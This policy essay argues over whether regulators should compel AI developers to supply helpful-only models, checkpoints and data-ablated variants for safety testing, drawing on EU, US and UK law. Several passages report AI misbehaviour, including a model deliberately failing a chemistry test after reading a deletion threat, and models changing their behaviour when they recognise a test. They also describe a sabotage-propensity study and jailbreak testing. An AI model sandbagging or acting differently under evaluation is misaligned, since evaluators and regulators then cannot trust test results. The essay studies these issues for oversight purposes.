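# Should Regulators Require AI Developers to Supply Special Model Versions for Safety Testing?

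## What an evaluation-only variant is and what testers use it for

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, and some also let external evaluators test them. These evaluators may be government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or private bodies. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that external evaluators mostly tested the deployed model, which is the version users get, with its safety training and the filters around it. One likely reason was that they had little access to other versions.

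An evaluation-only variant is a version of a model that the developer keeps or makes for testing and does not offer to users. One example is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Another is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point during training. A third is a data-ablated model, which is trained without a chosen kind of document so that testers can compare it with the full model. Whether the law should require developers to supply these variants depends partly on what testers can learn from them and partly on whether they already exist.

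### How developers make a model, and where the variants branch off

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. The developer first collects and cleans an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. During pretraining, the model learns from these examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

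In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen datasets (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards good outputs while penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The developer alternates between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. This stage includes refusal training. The developer then builds the model into a product and adds components such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Refusal training, filters and monitoring make up the model's safeguards.

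A data-ablated model branches off first in training, because developers can't simply remove a document's influence from finished weights. Suppose testers suspect that a model recognises tests because it has read about them. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting a model's exposure to information about evaluation during training as one way to keep tests valid. Comparing a model trained without such documents to one trained with them would show how much difference they make. If the documents enter only in post-training, the model can branch off later and the developer has less training to repeat.

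Checkpoints can come from any stage of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared a series of checkpoints from Olmo3, an open-weight model, to track how its recognition of tests changed. The series ran from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and a round of training on preferred answers to a version that reasons at length. Developers guard such copies. OpenAI, for example, lists checkpoint encryption among the steps it took to secure the development of its GPT-6 Astra model.

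The helpful-only model branches off during post-training. If a developer trains its model to be helpful first and to refuse afterwards, the helpful-only model is the checkpoint between the two stages. But developers may train for several aims at once, including refusal, which leaves no such checkpoint. A helpful-only model then "must be developed explicitly" for testing, as Bowen and colleagues put it. The developer can run post-training again without the refusal examples, or train the finished model further until it stops refusing.

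Developers also use the label loosely. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", which could mean that some safeguards remained. Similarly, Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

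Switching off the filters does not produce a helpful-only model either. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A regulator who asked for "the model without safeguards" might therefore receive something like Mythos, with its refusal training intact.

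### What testers want to know

Some tests measure what a model can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing by O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the model in such a test to someone sitting an exam: it might answer questions about making biological or chemical agents, or look for flaws in software. If the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns nothing about what it knows. This is the main reason testers want a helpful-only model.

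Other tests, called propensity tests, measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it disables oversight to avoid a shutdown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers had four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, act as research assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the users and produced the replies from the assistants' software tools. The assistants received safety research tasks that they could quietly do badly, including some that aimed to change the model doing the work.

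The team confirmed no case of sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. Opus 4.5 and one other model often refused the work openly. The lack of confirmed sabotage is only limited evidence in the models' favour because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a model might sabotage research only when it predicts with high confidence that it won't be detected.

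A propensity test would naturally use the deployed model or something very close to it, because safety training is supposed to change the tendencies being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that helpful-only models are useful here too, since they could reveal leanings towards deception or power-seeking that safety training suppresses but does not remove. That seems right, but while such a finding would warn a regulator that the deployed model may still have these leanings, it would not show how often the model acts on them.

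Testers also check how well the safeguards hold. They try to get past the model's refusals and filters, a practice known as jailbreaking, and for this they need the deployed model with all its safeguards on. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so Bowen and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. They want it read together with a test of the unprotected model. If a model has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably, a company might reasonably offer it through a controlled interface. Publishing its weights would be riskier, since anyone could then train the refusals away.

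Checkpoints and data-ablated models mostly help with explanation: when an ability or tendency appeared, and which documents it came from.

| Version | What can the model do? | What does it tend to do? | How well do its safeguards hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Partial answer, as refusals can hide ability | Main evidence | Main evidence |
| Helpful-only model | Main evidence | Hints at tendencies that safety training may suppress | Shows what the safeguards hold back |
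| Checkpoint | Shows when an ability appeared | Shows when a tendency appeared | Can show what a stage of safety training added |
| Data-ablated model | Shows whether an ability depends on the missing documents | Shows whether a tendency depends on them | Little direct use |

### Why a test can mislead

A model may score low on a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to draw it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. For example, a tester might give it a tool for running code and fifty attempts at a hacking problem instead of one. This takes time, which external evaluators often lack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week.

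Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms. In a 2025 experiment that O'Brien recounts, OpenAI's o3 model came across a note threatening high-scoring models with deletion, worked out the right answers to a chemistry test, and then submitted a failing set of answers.

Sandbagging usually requires evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. For example, a model might notice that a supposed company's files all date from the same minute, conclude that the company is simulated, and follow the rules more strictly than it otherwise would. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

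However, such suspicion does not always ruin a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. If real users will set the same odd, high-stakes tasks, the model will presumably be equally suspicious in real use, so the test is still a fair guide to how it will act.

Testers with white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal states as well as its outputs, have another way to check. They can look for signs inside the network that the model is treating a scenario as a test, even when its written reasoning never mentions one. The level of access is separate from the version of the model being tested. Charnock and colleagues list both checkpoints and helpful-only models under black-box access, where the tester only sends questions and reads answers. A law could therefore require access to a variant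 without requiring the developer to hand over its weights.

The last term, fidelity, means how closely a variant matches the deployed model in everything except the intended difference. A helpful-only model that lost some chemistry skill along with its refusals would have poor fidelity for a chemistry test. Checkpoints can have the same problem, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change enough during a testing period of 20 business days to make the tested version too different from the deployed one. METR (2026), a private evaluator, dated its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before the launch, and elsewhere labels the snapshot it used "Model 3 Early". How far those observations apply to the launched model depends on what the developer changed in between.

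### Sharing, retaining and building

A legal requirement to "supply" a variant could mean three different things, which a fictional company, Norvale, can illustrate. Norvale is about to release its first model, Norvale-1. It mixed refusal examples in throughout post-training. On release day, its servers will hold the final weights, the last pretraining checkpoint and four post-training checkpoints. Thirty days later, an automatic routine will delete everything except the final weights. Norvale has never made a helpful-only or data-ablated version.

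In the first week after release, an evaluator notices that Norvale-1 sometimes hides its mistakes, and asks for the second post-training checkpoint to see whether the behavior was already present. Because that checkpoint exists, a duty to share is enough. Norvale has to arrange secure access and answer questions, but it doesn't have to make a new model version.

Suppose the evaluator notices the habit three months after release, when the checkpoint no longer exists. A duty to share it would not help by then. Only a duty to retain checkpoints would have saved it, and that duty must apply before anyone knows which checkpoint will matter. Testers do run into a mild form of this problem. For one comparison, Souly and colleagues had to use the released Opus 4.5 because the preview snapshot was not available. They expected the result to carry over because the two versions had scored similarly on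 other measures, but they could not check it directly.

If the evaluator wants to know what Norvale-1 could tell a would-be poisoner, neither duty helps. Norvale trained for helpfulness and refusal together, so no checkpoint is a helpful model without refusal training. Only a duty to build would oblige Norvale to make one. A data-ablated version would also require a duty to build, but Norvale might have to repeat pretraining to make it. That is a much heavier demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

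Which duty a request falls under thus depends on how the developer trained its model. If Norvale had trained for helpfulness first and refusal second, and had saved a checkpoint in between, the same request for a helpful-only model would have been a request to share an existing file. A rule that specifies only the variant would require an afternoon's work from one company and a new round of training from another.

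Existing proposals mix the duties in ways that are easy to miss. Apollo Research recommends parity, under which outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside testers do not need it. For variants, that is a duty to share. But Apollo also recommends that evaluators get, at minimum, a version with reduced safeguards, which a company in Norvale's position could provide only by building one. Bowen and colleagues would require developers to tell approved government bodies what a model can do with and without its safeguards. Norvale would need to build a helpful-only model to produce those results, but it would not have to share the model.

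A duty to share model variants, without a duty to make them, may also discourage developers from making them. If Norvale's safety team proposes making a helpful-only model for internal tests, the company's lawyers may reply that evaluators could then demand it, and that the safest course is not to make one. It is hard to say how strong this incentive would be, but it has not stopped Anthropic, which engages outside testers to work on versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

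## What current law and agreements let regulators demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand access to most versions of a model that a developer already has, but no EU rule clearly obliges the developer to keep a version for later testing or to make a new one. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government testers rely mostly on agreements with companies, through which they often receive models with reduced safeguards. This access lasts only as long as the company, and sometimes its home government, allows it.

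### The European Commission's power to request access

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the EU market. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Article 92 of the Act lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the information it requested earlier was not enough (European Commission, *Article 92*, as of July 2026). The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

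For either purpose, the Commission can request access through an API (the interface that lets outside software send questions to a model) or other technical means. The request must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began on August 2, 2026.

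Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, checkpoints or helpful-only models. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), however, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If the safety team at Norvale, the fictional company, can load an early checkpoint of Norvale-1, the Commission can ask to do the same.

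Article 2 also requires access without "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is clearly such a constraint, since it sits between the evaluator and the model. Refusal training is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that refusals impede a capability test just as a filter does. The company could reply that the rule covers restrictions on access to the model, and that refusals are part of the model itself. The company's reading fits the wording better. However, the dispute matters only if no version without refusals exists, because the Commission can request one if it does.

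A company might also object that its helpful-only model was never on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and prototyping before release. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines answer most of this objection, because they treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. Under the guidelines, a checkpoint or helpful-only version of Norvale-1 is part of Norvale-1. A data-ablated model that Norvale had pretrained separately would probably be a different model, and if Norvale never released it, the Commission might have no power to request it. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

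If a helpful-only variant is missing, the Commission could also use its access to the weights to make one without ordering the company to do so. The Commission, or the experts it appoints, could make a rough version by training away the model's refusals. This version might have lower fidelity than one from the company, which knows how it trained the model. Article 2 does not expressly mention retraining, so the Commission would be wise to include it in the decision that requests access. Retraining would not bring back a deleted checkpoint, and testers would also need the training data to make a data-ablated model.

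Only the Commission has these powers. A private evaluator such as METR can use them only if the Commission appoints it as an expert. The Commission must also know what to ask for. Article 92 allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing before requesting access. That would be a good time to ask which versions the company has and when it plans to delete them.

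### A helpful-only version, "if it exists"

Most leading Western developers have accepted more routine duties by signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

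The EU's most direct rule on model versions is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Under Appendix 3.4, a company must give its evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to external evaluators. A company must bring them in as part of the full risk assessment before release, unless the new model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find anyone qualified.

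Another clause, Measure 3.5, applies after release. It requires the company to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. It again gives the helpful-only model as an example of the latter, with the same condition, "if it exists".

The clause requires Norvale to let qualified evaluators use a helpful-only model if it has one, but does not require it to make one. Without such a model, Norvale may still have to share another version, because the duty covers whichever version has the fewest mitigations. Its earliest post-training checkpoint has had less refusal training than the final model, so evaluators could ask for that before release. Their claim would be weaker after release, because the version they request must then correspond to the one on the market, and an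 early checkpoint might be much less capable.

Appendix 3.4 requires some kinds of access only "as appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the requirement depends on whether the evaluation needs the version, not on Norvale's preference.

The glossary could also be used to argue that a company must build a version without safeguards if it doesn't already have one. For risk assessment, the glossary defines "model" as all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions and the corresponding ones that "have limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". Elsewhere, it defines "including" as introducing a required minimum. On this reading, a company has not properly assessed its model until it has assessed a version without safeguards.

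I would not expect this argument to succeed.

The glossary's statement that there "may be" many versions of a model describes what companies happen to have. Both clauses that mention helpful-only models also include the words "if it exists", which would be pointless if the glossary already required such a model. The definition still has some effect, because a company that has an unprotected version can't leave it out of the risk assessment on the grounds that users never see it.

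The rules on elicitation could also indirectly require a company to build a special version. Appendix 3.2 requires a company's evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and it lists fine-tuning among the methods. If Norvale planned to publish its model's weights, its evaluators would have to train away the refusals, because criminals could do the same. The result would effectively be a helpful-only model, and external evaluators could then ask for it. The argument would be weaker if Norvale offered the model only through an API, because jailbreaks might be enough to match what misusers could do. In either case, the company chooses its methods, as long as they are at least state of the art.

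The Code's retention rules cover documents but not models. Companies must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The security rules apply until a company publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, so the drafters evidently expected companies to delete some models. The Code also requires reproducible evaluations, and nobody can repeat a test on a deleted version. But its examples of how to show reproducibility involve test data, code and documentation, not old versions of the model.

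Norvale's automatic deletion of checkpoints after thirty days would therefore break no clear rule. But if the European Commission had already requested a checkpoint, Norvale could be fined for failing to provide access. The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these might include preserving a checkpoint. However, it needs urgent grounds and initial evidence of an infringement, and Norvale may have deleted the checkpoint by the time the Commission has both.

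Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. If testing helpful-only models became standard across the industry, the AI Office could argue that state-of-the-art evaluation requires making one. A company could fairly object that regulators should tell it about such a duty before fining it.

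### How proportionality limits EU demands

Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than other suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court of Justice set out this test in its 1990 *Fedesa* judgment. A developer could invoke this test together with the EU Charter's protection of intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business.

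Suppose Norvale had made a helpful-only model and the Commission wanted to test its knowledge of poisons. Requesting this model would be suitable, because refusals in the deployed model would hide that knowledge. If the evaluators only needed to ask questions and read answers, API access would be enough, and a demand for the weights would probably fail the legal test. If they suspected sandbagging and needed to examine the model's internal states, they would have a better case for more access. Norvale might offer to run the tests itself and report the results. That would be less burdensome, but it would not serve the purpose if the Commission wanted to check Norvale's own results.

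Regulation 2026/1755 builds part of this test into the procedure. The Commission must specify the components and technical means it wants, and the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. A demand for "all versions" would be easy to challenge, so the Commission would be much safer naming one version and explaining why the deployed model would not be enough.

Proportionality limits the Commission's powers but cannot create new ones, so the Commission would need a legal basis for ordering Norvale to build a helpful-only model even if the model were cheap to make and the risk were grave. The EU's legislators could provide that basis, and courts would probably review their choice more leniently than a one-off order that stretched Article 92. In *Fedesa*, which concerned a ban on hormones in farming, the Court held that it would overturn the legislature's choice only if the measure was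 manifestly inappropriate. A duty to build helpful-only versions would be easiest to defend if it applied only to models that show signs of dangerous abilities, in line with the Code's principle that scrutiny should match the risk.

### Agreements and an unpublished framework in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, is the US government's main civilian tester of AI models. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

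This is good evidence that sharing variants with a government is practical, but weaker evidence that building them is, because NIST does not say whether developers made these versions for CAISI or already had them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with agreements. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

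In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it.

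The order refers only to models, so it leaves open whether the government should receive the deployed version or one without safeguards. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme by order alone, because he would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order relies on no existing statute.

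The framework might be more specific about versions, but the public cannot check. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News found the document still unpublished on September 10. The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) regards which models the framework covers as an open question.

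The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This view has some support. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that fears another such order has a strong reason to hand over whatever version the government requests. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because it gives other evaluators no access and a company can't easily challenge a request that is formally optional.

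### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Developers do not have to use such evaluators or give them any particular version of the model.

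New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to be more like California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years beyond the model's deployment. The records would have helped a later tester repeat the method, but not recover a deleted checkpoint.

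CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A state bill requiring companies to share existing model variants might therefore have a chance, since several companies already share them with CAISI. Requiring companies to build new ones would depart further from current practice.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors and give them "sufficient access". In July 2026, the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act*, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according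 to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Whether "sufficient access" would include a helpful-only model depends on what the auditor has to verify. Under the draft, auditors would check that the company follows its own safety framework and that the framework is adequate. If Norvale's framework relied on tests of a helpful-only model, the auditor would have a good reason to see that model. If the framework never mentioned one, the auditor could criticise the omission but might have no power to make Norvale correct it.

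The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Officials could demand a model's weights, code and training data, which would let them make some variants themselves. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

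### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of models is voluntary. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

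The Telegraph reported that the US administration dropped its request in October, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately commented.

A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so there were no British sales for the condition to cover. If Britain ordered a company to share a model and the United States formally prohibited it from doing so, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. The EU could face the same conflict, and its code of practice already lets companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it.

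### Can a government order a company to create software?

Another objection to a duty to build is that the state would be making a company create something it does not want to exist. The best-known test of this objection is Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI.

The FBI had a locked iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On February 16, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI get past this protection. Apple could comply by writing software for that one phone that would switch off the erasure and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer. The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

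Apple asked the court to withdraw the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and warned that other investigators would soon want the same software. It also argued that code is speech, so the order would force it to say something it disagreed with. The government replied that writing software was not an unreasonable burden for a company that did so every day. In late March, the FBI got into the phone with outside help and the government dropped its demand, so no court settled the argument.

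In a New York drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein did rule, refusing on February 29 to make Apple unlock an older iPhone even though it already had the means to do so. He concluded that Congress had considered what help companies must give investigators and had not imposed this duty on Apple, so the court could not use the All Writs Act to impose it. He also found that Apple was too remote from the crime, that the burden was too great and that the government had not shown it needed Apple's help. A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

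The government's demand in the New York case was more like a demand to share than a demand to build, and the government still lost, mainly because it had no statute to rely on. Congress has passed statutes that do require companies to build things for the state. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, for example, requires phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. An AI developer would also find it harder than Apple to argue that it was a bystander, since the government would be testing the developer's own product.

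A new statute would not remove the speech argument, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment. A developer might argue that refusal training expresses its values, and that a helpful-only model would force it to express the opposite. US courts have accepted that code can be speech, but they have also allowed the government to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did. A helpful-only model that only a few testers see has a practical purpose and conveys no message to the public. A narrow duty to build one would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, though a developer could point out that *Corley* concerned a ban on distributing code, not an order to write it.

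British law shows that even a clear power to order changes to a product has limits. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require communications companies to remove encryption the companies have applied. Apple reportedly received such an order in early 2025. It then stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in the UK and said it would never build a back door. An AI developer could similarly respond to a duty to build special test versions by keeping its model out of the country.

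### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

In 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards for military use, but Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of these safeguards. The Pentagon applied the label in March, according to the newsletter AI Central. The threat to use the Act therefore led to no ruling on whether the government can order a company to change a model.

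The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise contracts he considers necessary for national defence. The government might argue that a contract for a helpful-only model qualifies, since testers would use it to study weapons risks. However, the Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or for one it makes only for its own use and has filled no orders for in the past two years. Norvale could use the first exception if it had never made a helpful-only model, and perhaps the second if it had made one only for internal tests. A company that already supplies such models to CAISI might find both harder to use. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order despite these exceptions, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act permits this.

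The Defense Production Act's power to demand information is a firmer basis for a more modest duty to report information about models. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If Congress has kept the Act in force, a future president could use the same power to ask which variants a company has and what its tests of them found, without obtaining the variants themselves.

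## When to ask for a model without refusal training

A helpful-only model is worth asking for when refusals could change a regulator's conclusion. The regulator can often tell whether they could by doing simple arithmetic on the developer's existing test results.

### How refusals lower a score

Suppose an evaluator gives Norvale-1, a fictional model, 100 questions about making toxic chemicals. It refuses 60 and answers 40, getting 32 right. Refusals earn no marks, so it scores 32%, but it was right on 80% of the questions it attempted. If it would be equally accurate on the questions it refused, a version that answered everything would score 80%.

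The evaluator can't assume that, because models do not refuse at random. The refused questions are probably the most dangerous ones, and they may also be the hardest. If the model knew the answers to only half of them, it would score 62% without refusals. The evaluator knows only that the score would fall between 32% (if the model knew none of the answers) and 92% (if it knew all of them).

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the regulator's threshold. If Norvale must add safeguards once its model can answer 50% of the questions, the evaluator can't tell whether the rule applies and should ask for a helpful-only model. The uncertainty doesn't matter if the threshold is 25%, which the deployed model has already crossed, or 95%, which it would miss even if it had correctly answered every question it refused. This calculation assumes that the model did its best on the questions it answered.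 A deliberately vague answer lowers the score as much as a refusal does, but is harder to count.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. Astra refused about 24% of the questions if the adjustment leaves refused questions out, or about 15% if it counts refusals as correct answers. The raw and adjusted scores are both above OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, which marks the top fifth of the human experts who took the test, so a helpful-only model wasn't needed to show that Astra had crossed that level.

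A regulator should therefore ask for the refusal rate along with every score. Developers can easily provide it, and it will sometimes show that a special version is unnecessary.

### What a regulator can do with the result

Refusals don't protect against someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief can train them away and run the model without filters. Testing a helpful-only model therefore gives a fairly direct estimate of what the thief would gain. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Claude Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. To decide how much security to require against such a theft, a regulator needs to know what the model can do without refusals.

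If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer can't take them back. The helpful-only score may then be too low, because outsiders can also train the model to become better at harmful tasks. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied this possibility by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model with unpublished weights that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. A regulator judging an open release should want a test like this one and treat a helpful-only score as a minimum estimate of the model's harmful capabilities.

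A jailbreak usually gives an attacker less than having the weights would. It may work on some requests and fail on others, and filters can still block the answers. The helpful-only model's score therefore roughly indicates the most a jailbreak could yield, and the regulator needs a separate test of how often jailbreaks succeed.

Bowen and colleagues describe how to combine the two results. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses unreliably, it may be safe to release, though the company should fix the refusals before its next, more capable model. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, a company that offers it through an API should not let customers train it further without very strong safeguards.

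They also consider the objection that a company should only have to show either that its model can't do serious harm or that its safeguards work, not both. They answer that the second result helps everyone plan for later models. For a single release, however, the objection is partly right. If a helpful-only model clearly lacks dangerous abilities, the company shouldn't have to prove much about its refusals. But a company whose model is excellent at refusing harmful requests should still have to test a helpful-only model, since refusals offer no protection once someone else has the weights.

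### Would harmless questions do instead?

Bowen and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on four models from 2024. Companies keep helpful-only versions private, so the researchers instead estimated the models' abilities with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but they are bland enough that the models almost never refused.

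To test the safeguards, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that an attacker might make. A filter picked out the 39 that were clearly unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether each model complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with only 10–15%. GPT-4o therefore needed better refusals, while o1 mainly needed protection for its weights. A knowledge test alone would not have shown this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1.

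These conclusions depend heavily on where the regulator sets the limit. Bowen and colleagues note that if a score of 60% is too high, GPT-4o should not be on the market without stronger safeguards, but if scores up to 80% are allowed, all four models might be acceptable. The compliance figures are also rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six requests.

The experiment supports reporting two kinds of result, but it also weakens the case for requiring a helpful-only model, because the team measured dangerous knowledge without one. Anthropic did something similar with a much harder task when it tested Claude Mythos 5. It asked six biologists, each working with an AI expert, to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist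 teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace rare expertise in developing new weapons. Because the task was defensive, the company could use the final model without worrying about refusals.

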